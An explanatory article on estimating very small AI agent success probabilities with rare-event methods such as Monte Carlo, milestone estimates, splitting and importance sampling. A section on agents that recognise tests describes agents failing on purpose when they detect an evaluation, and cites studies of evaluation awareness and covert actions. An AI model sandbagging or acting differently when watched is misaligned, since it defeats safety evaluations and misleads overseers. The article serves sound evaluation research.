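# Estimating very small AI task success rates with rare-event simulation

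## Why small success probabilities are hard to measure

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that happen too rarely to count directly. Physicists developed the first of these methods in the 1940s and 1950s to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. Engineers later used them to study failures of computer and telephone networks, and chemists used them to study slow changes in molecules. People who test AI agents now have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. Some tasks are so hard for a given agent that it might complete them once in ten thousand attempts, or less often. An evaluator who runs the agent a few hundred times on such a task will usually see only failures.

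The evaluator wants to estimate the success probability, p, which is the chance that one unaided attempt completes the task for a stated agent, prompt, budget and environment. A small p can still matter because agents in use make many attempts. If p is 2 in 10,000, an agent that makes 5,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language models in general, which people use so much that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to turn up in deployment. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) observe in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks that could do serious harm.

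### A task with a known answer

Nobody knows the true success probability of a real task this hard, which makes it awkward to check a method of estimation against one. An invented task avoids the difficulty. Suppose that an agent must reproduce the result of a published paper, and that its progress has three milestones, meaning named pieces of partial progress that an evaluator can check:

- M1: the agent installs the software. It gets this far with probability 0.1.
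- M2: the agent trains the model. From M1 it gets this far with probability 0.05.
- M3: the agent matches the figure in the paper, which completes the task. From M2 it does so with probability 0.02.

There is also a second route. From M1 the agent can succeed with probability 0.001 without ever passing M2. It might, for instance, find the original authors' trained model online and produce the figure from that. The true success probability is therefore

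p = 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.001) = 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000. Half of all successes go through M2 and half go round it.

### Counting successes

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the agent n times from the beginning and divide the number of successes by n. Statisticians call this plain (or crude, or naive) Monte Carlo. It is an estimator, a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data. How good an estimator is depends on its bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average guess over many repetitions of the whole procedure. An estimator is unbiased if this gap is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as p.

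Plain Monte Carlo is unbiased. Its variance follows from the fact that each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Such a score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides that by n, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/n. For small p the standard deviation is hard to interpret by itself. An error of 0.001 would be trivial if p were one half, and ruinous if p were 2 in 10,000. The more useful figure is the relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the true probability:

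relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1 and the formula reduces to 1/√(np), so the relative error depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred expected successes, which at p = 1 in 100,000 means about ten million runs. For a fixed relative error, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to 1/p (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999, *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*). Cutting the standard deviation by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many trials (Kahn and Mann, 1957, *Monte Carlo*).

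| Success probability | Average number of runs per success | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |

All run counts are rounded. If one attempt at the reproduction task takes an hour, the 500,000 runs in the third row would take about 57 years of agent time.

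Now suppose that the evaluator can do 600 runs. On average, 60 will install the software, 3 will also train the model, and 0.12 will complete the task. The probability that all 600 fail is 0.9998 to the power 600, or about 0.887, so the evaluator reports an estimate of zero about 89% of the time. In nearly 11% of cases exactly one run succeeds, and the estimate is 1 in 600, more than eight times too high. Two or more runs succeed less than 1% of the time. The estimator is unbiased, because these outcomes average to exactly 2 in 10,000, but with 600 runs it cannot give an estimate close to the true rate. Its relative error is about 290%.

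Because p is unknown, evaluators usually estimate the standard deviation by putting the observed success rate into the formula. If every attempt fails, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the measurement looks perfectly precise when the data are least informative about the size of p.

### What an unbroken run of failures can establish

Six hundred failures without a success still place an upper bound on the success probability. If that probability were p, then n independent runs would all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. This means that if p were larger than 3/n, a record with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time. At 97.5% confidence, the bound is about 3.7/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*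 (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) credits bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

For the reproduction task, 600 failures give an upper bound of 3/600, or 1 in 200. This bound is correct but 25 times the actual success probability. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs with no successes. The bound holds only if the runs are independent and are done under the conditions the evaluator cares about. If the server that supplies the software was down throughout the test, the 600 failures share one cause and provide little more evidence than a single run.

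So plain Monte Carlo gives the evaluator an upper bound that shrinks slowly and, usually, an estimate of zero, because most runs only measure the first step. Based on the averages above, about 540 of 600 runs end before the software is installed, and these contain no information about how well the agent trains models or matches figures.

### Splitting and importance sampling

One remedy is splitting, or multilevel splitting, which spends more of the effort on runs that have already made progress toward success. The evaluator chooses a series of levels between the start and success. When a run reaches a level for the first time, the evaluator copies it, and the copies continue independently. Each copy carries a weight that corrects for the copying, so if one run becomes two, each counts for half. The method relies on writing a small probability as a product of larger ones, which are the chance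 of reaching the first level, the chance of reaching the second for runs that have reached the first, and so on up to success. Glasserman and colleagues quote the rule as Kahn and Harris gave it in 1951 for particles passing through matter, where a particle that enters a more important region becomes two particles of half the weight. They also describe a simple unbiased estimate, which divides the number of runs that succeed by the largest number that could have succeeded, given all the copying. Kahn and Mann attribute the idea and the name to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, along with a companion technique, Russian roulette, which ends some of the unpromising samples at random and gives extra weight to the survivors.

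Splitting spread unevenly beyond physics. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth's 1950s work on the shapes of polymer molecules as another early application. According to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), people then more or less forgot the idea until the 1990s, when it became popular in chemistry, molecular dynamics and the study of networks. That may be a slight overstatement, since Glasserman and colleagues cite closely related methods from 1970 and 1979. In *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (2007), Cérou and Guyader called splitting a widespread technique and named reliability, telecommunications and aircraft management as areas that need it.

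In the other family, importance sampling, the evaluator replaces the agent's own behaviour with a different distribution, the proposal, in which the rare event is common, and then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change. Kahn and Mann explain it with a pair of dice. The chance of throwing a total of three is 1/18. If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, the chance of a three rises to 2/9, four times as high. Counting each three as a quarter of a success brings the average back to 1/18, but the relative error for the same number of throws is less than half of what it was. If the loading of the second die may depend on how the first one fell, every throw can be made to total three, each with a weight of 1/18, and the estimate has no variance at all. Working out this perfect loading takes at least as much computation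 as solving the original problem, so in practice people look for a proposal that is roughly right.

Importance sampling also grew out of work on radiation shields. In *Particle histories for plane slabs* (1948), Kahn looked for a compromise between many simple particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. A 1949 paper by Gerald Goertzel, listed in the bibliography of *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022), has "importance functions" in its title. Kahn and Marshall (1953) presented importance sampling to operations researchers as one of several ways to get the same accuracy from a smaller sample. Glasserman and colleagues report that it later produced dramatic gains in the study of queues and highly reliable systems, but they warn that a badly chosen proposal distribution can do worse than plain simulation.

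Splitting leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but the evaluator must be able to stop a run, copy it and resume it. Importance sampling needs no copying, but the evaluator must know the probability of each sampled run under both the agent and the proposal, since the run's weight is the ratio of the two. Kahn and Mann recommended splitting for cases where the sampling distribution is not available explicitly and samples can only be generated by a complicated process.

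### The milestone estimate

For AI agents, this work began with a method that Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They wanted to estimate how likely a language model was to complete tasks that full runs almost never completed, such as setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

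1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones M1, M2, …, Mk, on the assumption that an agent can complete the task only by passing all of them in that order.
2. For each milestone the evaluator builds a prepared start, a state in which the preceding milestones are already complete. Phuong and colleagues took these states from a human-written "golden" solution.
3. The agent runs several times from each prepared start, and the evaluator records the fraction of runs that reach the next milestone.
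4. The evaluator multiplies the fractions.

The result is the milestone estimate, the product of success rates measured separately from one milestone to the next:

estimate = (rate from the start to M1) × (rate from M1 to M2) × … × (rate from M(k−1) to Mk).

The description above simplifies the original method a little. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation that started by treating every value of each milestone's success rate as equally likely. They reported the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval. Given the data and that starting assumption, there is a 97.5% probability that the success probability lies below this value. When the agent could not complete the milestones either, they let a human expert choose among its proposed actions and discounted the result to account for the help.

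The appeal of the product is easy to see on the reproduction task. Divide 600 runs equally, 200 from each start. If the prepared starts are representative of the states the agent reaches by itself, the evaluator should expect about 20 successes at the first milestone, 10 at the second and 4 at the third. None of these is a large number, but an estimate of zero has become unlikely. The product has a standard deviation of about 65% of its own mean, where the plain estimate from 600 complete runs had one of about 290%. The milestone runs are also shorter, since each covers only a part of the task. Højmark and colleagues prove a general version of this: when p really is the product of the milestone rates, N runs at every milestone give a variance no larger than N complete runs do. (Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the inequality also holds for the exact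 one.)

One published result shows how low an upper bound the product of milestone probabilities can give with very little data. Phuong and colleagues gave a task called "Implement paper", with four milestones, to two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, each model failed all ten of its unguided runs at every milestone, and the reported upper bound on the success probability was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures of the complete task would have given a 97.5% upper bound of about 9%, more than two hundred times higher. The two kinds of bound are not strictly comparable, because a credible interval depends on the prior and doesn't control the error rate at each possible value of p. But the number of runs is the same in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the task can only be completed by way of the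 milestones and that the prepared starts resemble the states an unaided agent would reach.

The milestone estimate resembles splitting, since both multiply rates between intermediate stages. Højmark and colleagues compare it to subset simulation, a relative of splitting from reliability engineering, and note that the two methods obtain the starting states for later stages differently. They recommend that evaluators draw on the older rare-event literature. Researchers have since begun applying some of that literature to language models, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* still describes the field as in its infancy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a form of multilevel splitting to a model's internal activations and reports that this gave fewer estimates of zero than its baselines did.

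On the reproduction task, the milestone estimate averages 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. This is half the true success probability because the product leaves out the route that never passes M2. Adding more runs would make the evaluator more certain of the estimate without correcting this error.

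## Stating which probability is being estimated

The reproduction task has a success probability of 2 in 10,000 by construction. For a real task, the evaluator has to decide which attempts the probability refers to. "Twice in 10,000 attempts" could describe attempts with one prompt on one machine, or attempts spread over many wordings of the task and two versions of the agent's software. These two rates can differ by orders of magnitude, and a method that is unbiased for one is generally biased for the other.

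The success probability p(c) of an attempt depends on its conditions c, such as the wording of the prompt. An evaluator who keeps c the same in every run estimates p(c), but if they draw a new c for each run, they estimate the average of p(c) over the distribution c was drawn from.

### Sources of randomness

Two attempts at the same task can end differently for several reasons:

- Token sampling: a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far.
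- Inference software: the programs that run the model round and group their calculations slightly differently from one request to the next.
- Tools and environment: downloads time out, web pages change, and programs finish in a different order.
- Prompt: people word the same request in different ways.
- Task variant: the details of the task differ, such as which paper the agent must reproduce.
- Scaffold: the software that connects the model to its tools may differ between users.
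- Grader: a person or model that judges the result may judge it differently the second time.

Evaluators often try to remove the randomness in sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token. If nothing else is random, every run with a given prompt is then identical, and the success probability is either 0 or 1. For example, if a task requires 40 correct single-token choices in a row and the agent makes each correctly with probability 0.81, it succeeds under ordinary sampling with probability 0.81⁴⁰, or about 2 in 10,000. At temperature zero it succeeds every time, because the correct choice is always the most likely one. It would fail every time if a wrong choice were the most likely one at even a single step.

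At temperature zero, the probability of a rare behaviour usually drops to 0. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1, with 10,000 answers drawn for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

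Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent fully repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, running each configuration ten times. At temperature zero, the share of problems that Qwen3-32B solved in one scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. The success probability at temperature zero can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, but it then depends on rounding and on the environment, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of either. Temperature can also change the average success rate. In a single scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both temperatures it was tested at. An evaluator should therefore treat the temperature as part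 of the agent.

The same goes for rules that cut off unlikely tokens. A common rule samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. If the route round M2 in the reproduction task always begins with one unlikely token, the cutoff makes that route impossible, and the success probability falls from 2 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect an agent's success rate, though the evidence on how much is thin. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks, but this was with one trial per task, and the noise in a single trial was about two tasks. Averaging over scaffolds makes little sense unless the agent's users use a mixture of them, so evaluators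 normally pick one and name it.

Grading errors matter more when successes are rare. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with tools and images, isolated the noise from grading by having a model grade the same recorded trajectories three times. Grading alone gave the success rate a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. That hardly matters at success rates of around 42%, but a grader that wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 failed attempts would turn a true rate of 2 in 10,000 into a measured rate of 12 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes, and the 74% they report is sensitive to them. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests.

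### Variation between task variants

Suppose that 1% of the variants of a task have a success probability of 0.02 and the agent can never complete the rest. The mean is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000, the same as for the reproduction task. Now let the agent make 100 independent attempts at one randomly chosen variant. It succeeds at least once with probability

0.01 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 0.0087, or 0.87%.

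If every variant had the mean success probability of 0.02%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or 1.98%. That is more than twice the chance when the mean is the same but only 1% of variants are possible, because repeated attempts at an impossible variant are wasted. When only 1% are possible, the agent's chance of succeeding on one random variant cannot exceed 1%, however many attempts it makes.

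If attempts are independent given the variant, putting the mean success probability into the formula for repeated attempts never underestimates the chance of at least one success averaged over variants, because (1 − p)ᴮ is convex in p (Jensen's inequality). But the estimate can be dangerously low for a user who chooses the variant. A user who knows which variants the agent can solve and makes 100 attempts at one of them succeeds at least once with probability 87%.

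Real tasks vary a lot in this way. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. If every problem had that success probability, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever.

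Changing only the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimate that one model, Phi-4, gave a harmful answer to one of the original requests about once in a million times, and to one of its rewrites 19% of the time. Of the 25 rewrites, this one drew harmful answers most often, so it isn't typical, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude for other requests too.

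An evaluator who wants the mean over variants should therefore spread the runs out. With V variants and R runs on each, the variance of the estimated mean is

(variance of p between variants)/V + (average of p(1 − p))/(VR).

More runs per variant shrink only the second term. In the example above, one run on each of 600 variants gives a relative error of about 290%, the same as plain Monte Carlo on a single task with this mean. Putting all 600 runs on one random variant gives a relative error of more than 1,000%. That variant is usually impossible, and the evaluator learns from 600 failures only that it is very hard.

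### Three targets in recent work

Researchers studying rare behaviour in language models have estimated different probabilities, which are easy to confuse because they are all small and describe a model's output.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the input random and the output deterministic. They draw a prompt x from a distribution D and ask how often the model's most likely next token M(x) is a particular token t:

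Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

The prompts are strings of independently drawn tokens, and the estimated probabilities lie between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates the same kind of probability. For an agent, the equivalent would be the share of task variants it solves at temperature zero in a deterministic environment. This share could be zero even if the agent solves every variant once in a thousand attempts at a higher temperature.

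Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make both random. Each query xᵢ has an elicitation probability pᵢ, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. From these they define three kinds of risk over n queries:

- worst-query risk, the largest of p₁, …, pₙ;
- behaviour frequency, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold;
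- aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

Jones and colleagues forecast these risks for a large number of queries from a much smaller sample. They assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. After a transformation, they fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities and extrapolate it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For an agent, the queries would be task variants. The evaluator would first need to estimate the success probability on each variant, which is the hard part when attempts are long and successes are rare. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this difficulty by calculating the probability of one specific harmful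 text instead of sampling many answers.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the input, treats the output as random, and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the event occurs among the model's possible continuations. For an agent, this corresponds to the success probability on one variant with one prompt. Of the three, it is the closest to the quantity the milestone estimate targets, but an agent's trajectory also contains tool results, which add randomness from outside the model.

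Here is what each target would be in the example where 1% of variants have a success probability of 0.02:

| Target | What varies | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Variants only, at temperature zero | Somewhere from 0 to 1%, depending on whether the temperature-zero run succeeds on the solvable variants |
| Jones and colleagues, aggregate risk | 100 random variants, one sampled attempt at each | 1.98% on average |
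| Jones and colleagues, worst-query risk | 100 random variants | 0.02 with probability 63%, otherwise 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled attempts at one chosen variant | 0.02 or 0 |

### Agents that recognise a test

Every run of an evaluation takes place in a test, even if the evaluator varies the prompt and the task. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, its success probability there differs from its probability outside the test, and extra runs only measure the test probability more precisely. For example, if an agent with a success probability of 2 in 10,000 recognises the test in 9 out of 10 runs and then fails on purpose, its success probability falls to 2 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo, splitting and importance sampling would all converge to the lower rate, because each is unbiased for the agent's behaviour under the conditions in which it runs. An upper bound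 calculated from runs that all failed also applies only to those conditions.

By 2026, leading models were fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound on what models notice without being asked. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

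The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies from the same year. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same when they wrote that they were being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that writing this made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

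These findings concern refusals, covert actions and benchmark behaviour, not success on tasks that an agent almost never completes. They make it plausible that some agents do worse in a test of dangerous abilities, because a refusal counts as a failure, but they don't show how much to correct the estimated success rate. The estimate could also be too high, since Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that its actions have no consequences.

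One possible remedy is to alter the model's internal activations so that it behaves in the test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits Hua and colleagues with doing this in 2025 for a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Because this approach measures the altered model, the evaluator has to argue that the original has the same success probability. Li and colleagues more modestly recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

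### Single attempts and campaigns

The success probability p refers to one attempt. The risk from an agent in use often depends on a campaign of many attempts at the same task, and then what a failed attempt leaves behind also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse this for a task with k milestones that the agent must pass in order. They count tries at a single milestone, so a run that passes two milestones and fails at the third uses three tries. Suppose every try succeeds with probability p and the campaign lasts for B tries.

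If each failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can end at any of B − k + 1 tries and each streak has probability pᵏ, so the chance of completing the task is about B·pᵏ when this is small. If the agent keeps every milestone it passes, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B tries. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them, so the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k! when Bp is small. With four milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 tries, the chance of completion is about 1 in 10 billion if failures erase progress and about 4 in a million if the agent keeps its milestones.

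The difference is also large for the reproduction task. If we ignore the route that bypasses M2, an agent that starts again after every failure needs about 11,000 tries on average, while one that keeps its progress needs 80 (10 to install the software, 20 to train the model and 50 to match the figure).

The choice of which probability to estimate changes what a record of failures can establish. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take one model's forty failures on the "Implement paper" task, ten at each milestone, and ask what is the longest campaign for which the evaluator could say, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task.

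1. Forty failures have a probability of at least 2.5% only if the four milestone probabilities are small enough. Within that limit, their product is largest when all four are equal, at about 0.088, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 2.5%.
2. The product is then 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.
3. If failure erases all progress, the risk is at most (B − 3) times this product, which stays below 1% for up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
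4. If the agent keeps its progress, the worst case is again four equal probabilities. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 tries and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10 tries.

The same forty failures thus cover a campaign of 169 tries or one of 10, depending on how people will use the agent, which cannot be learned from the runs.

Both limits rest on the strong assumption that, after every possible history of the campaign, including anything the agent has stored in memory, the chance that the next try succeeds is no higher than the success probability at that milestone in the evaluation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that it isn't enough for this to hold on average, using a counterexample with two milestones, two tries and progress that the agent keeps. A hidden factor, present in a fraction r of campaigns, makes every try succeed, and without it every try fails.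 An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh, separate campaigns finds a success rate of r at both and calculates a campaign risk of r². The true risk is r, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If r is 1%, the calculated risk is 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is 1 in 100. The hidden factor might be something as ordinary as whether the agent's account has permission to rent computers.

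A shared cause therefore has opposite effects in two similar calculations. Among the task variants above, successes were concentrated in a few variants, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was lower than the value calculated from the mean. Here the agent needs several successes in sequence, and the same concentration makes that more likely.

The condition can also fail if the agent learns from its mistakes during the campaign, or if it does better from states it reaches itself than from the evaluation's prepared starts. The model also assumes there is no other route to success, but the reproduction task has other routes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list these limits and say that the evaluation does not test whether the milestone rates carry over to real use.

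### A template for the target

A complete statement of the target has the following parts:

- Agent: the model version, scaffold, temperature and any cutoff on unlikely tokens.
- Task: the prompt, the environment, the budget for one attempt, and the rule by which a grader decides that an attempt has succeeded.
- Average: each source of randomness that varies between runs, and the distribution it comes from.
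- Fixed conditions: everything that stays the same in every run and might be different in use.
- Unit: one attempt, or a campaign of a stated length, with a list of what carries over from one attempt to the next.
- Intended use: the setting that the estimate is meant to inform, and any evidence on whether the agent behaves the same way in a test.

For the reproduction task, an evaluator might write: "We estimate the probability that the September release of the model, in our standard scaffold at temperature 1 with no token cutoff, reproduces the main figure of this paper within an hour. We score success with a script that compares the two figures. We average over token sampling and over network conditions during one week. The paper, prompt and scaffold are the same in every run. The estimate is for one attempt that starts on a clean machine with no notes from earlier attempts. We want to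 use it for agents that work unsupervised on machines like ours. We have not checked whether the agent recognises the task as a test."

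## Running multilevel splitting step by step

To use splitting, an evaluator needs a progress measure, which assigns each state a number for how close it is to success. The state of an attempt is everything that affects how it continues, both in the agent's context (the text the model reads before it acts) and in its environment. A level is a threshold on the progress measure.

For the reproduction task, progress can be 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has installed the software, 2 once it has trained the model, and 3 once it has completed the task. A completed task counts as 3 even if the agent never trained a model. An attempt that finds the original authors' trained model online therefore jumps from 1 to 3, passing levels 2 and 3 at once.

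### The procedure

1. Start n independent attempts from the beginning. Run each one until it reaches level 1 or fails, for example by giving up or using up its budget.
2. Save the complete state of each attempt at the moment it first reaches the level. Record the fraction of the n attempts that got there.
3. Draw n times at random from the saved states, allowing repeats, and make one copy for each draw.
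4. Continue every copy with fresh randomness until it reaches the next level or fails.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each further level until the last one, which is success. If no attempt reaches some level, stop and report an estimate of zero.
6. Multiply the recorded fractions.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) gives nearly the same steps for estimating how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. *SPROUT* (2026), a training framework, already implements the saving step for agents by storing the environment and the matching context after each of the agent's turns, and it can resume from any of them.

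In a typical repetition on the reproduction task with n = 200, 20 attempts reach level 1, then 10 of 200 copies reach level 2, and 4 of 200 succeed. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. This is half the true value, because no attempt in this repetition found the authors' trained model.

In about 18% of repetitions, at least one attempt finds it. Suppose exactly one does, so 11 attempts reach level 2 and one of these has already succeeded. About 18 of the next 200 copies are then copies of that success, and about 4 of the others succeed as well. The estimate is 20/200 × 11/200 × 22/200, or about 6 in 10,000. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages 2 in 10,000, which is the true success probability and twice the average of the milestone estimate.

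### Fixed effort, fixed splitting and RESTART

The procedure above is called fixed effort because it runs the same number of attempts at every level. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, describe it alongside the older fixed splitting, in which every attempt that reaches level i is split into Rᵢ copies, with Rᵢ chosen by the evaluator in advance. A third method, RESTART, came from work on lost data packets in telecommunications. It also makes Rᵢ copies, but does so every time an attempt rises past the level. If these copies fall back below the level, all but one end, and the remaining one takes on their combined weight.

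In the table, n is the number of attempts at the start, m is the number of levels, including success, nᵢ is the number of attempts that reach level i, and S is the number of copies that succeed.

| Method | Copies made at level i | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effort | n in total, drawn from all attempts that reached the level | (n₁/n) × (n₂/n) × … × (nₘ/n) |
| Fixed splitting | Rᵢ for each attempt, the first time it reaches the level | S/(n × R₁ × … × Rₘ₋₁) |
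| RESTART | Rᵢ for each attempt, every time it rises past the level | S/(n × R₁ × … × Rₘ₋₁) |

For the reproduction task, an evaluator using fixed splitting might start 200 attempts, then make 10 copies of each attempt that reaches level 1 and 20 copies of each that reaches level 2. Four successes would then give an estimate of 4/(200 × 10 × 20), again 1 in 10,000. An attempt that jumps from level 1 to level 3 must count as 20 successes, because it would have been split into 20 copies at level 2. Counting it once would make its weight 20 times too small.

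With fixed splitting, the number of attempts can grow exponentially or fall to zero. If the real chance of reaching each next level is twice what the evaluator assumed, the number of attempts doubles at every level and is about a thousand times too large after ten levels. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) summarises the advice of Glasserman and colleagues as keeping the expected number of attempts stable from level to level. Hodgson and colleagues credit Lagnoux-Renaudie with one way to do this, which is to use a pilot run to choose the numbers of copies and a separate run to make the estimate.

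Fixed effort avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the number of runs beforehand. The random draws in step 3 add noise, since one saved state may get fifteen copies and another five. An evaluator who has 20 saved states and needs 200 copies can instead make exactly ten of each, which lowers the variance without adding bias. RESTART differs from fixed splitting only if progress can fall, as when an agent deletes software it had installed. If the progress measure records the furthest point an attempt has reached, the two methods are the same.

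### Why the estimate is unbiased

The proof uses the committor, which is the probability of eventual success from a given state. Give each of the n initial attempts a weight of 1/n. At any stage, multiply each attempt's weight by the committor of its current state and add up the results. Call this total V. On average, V never changes:

- At the start, every attempt has committor p, so V = p.
- When an attempt runs on to the next level, its committor may rise or fall, and it drops to 0 if the attempt fails. But the average of the committors it might end up with is equal to the committor it started from, because both are the chance of eventual success.
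- In fixed splitting, an attempt becomes Rᵢ copies that each carry 1/Rᵢ of its weight, so copying leaves V exactly as it was. In fixed effort, each of the n₁ attempts that reached the level gets n/n₁ copies on average, and each copy has n₁/n times the old weight. V then stays the same on average.
- At the end, every successful copy has committor 1 and every failed one has committor 0, so V is the total weight of the successes. This is the estimate.

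The estimate therefore equals p on average. This holds even though copies of the same attempt tend to succeed or fail together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent. Hodgson and colleagues credit the rigorous proof for both fixed splitting and fixed effort to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who also repaired a flaw in an earlier argument.

The argument holds only under certain conditions.

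**Each copy has the full state.** A copy that lacks something the original had may have a different committor. The state includes the remaining budget. If an attempt with a one-hour limit has spent 50 minutes installing the software, each of its copies must have ten minutes left. If the evaluator gives every copy a fresh hour, the estimate will usually be too high.

**Each copy continues as the agent would.** The evaluator can't give hints, change the prompt or lower the temperature after a copy, since any of these changes the chance of success. The copies should also make their random choices independently. If all ten copies of an attempt made the same choices, the estimate from fixed splitting would still be right on average, but nine of the copies would be wasted.

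The progress measure must rank every success above all intermediate levels, whatever route the attempt took. If the evaluator of the reproduction task discarded attempts that succeeded without training a model, the procedure would give an unbiased estimate of only the probability of success by the main route, which is 1 in 10,000.

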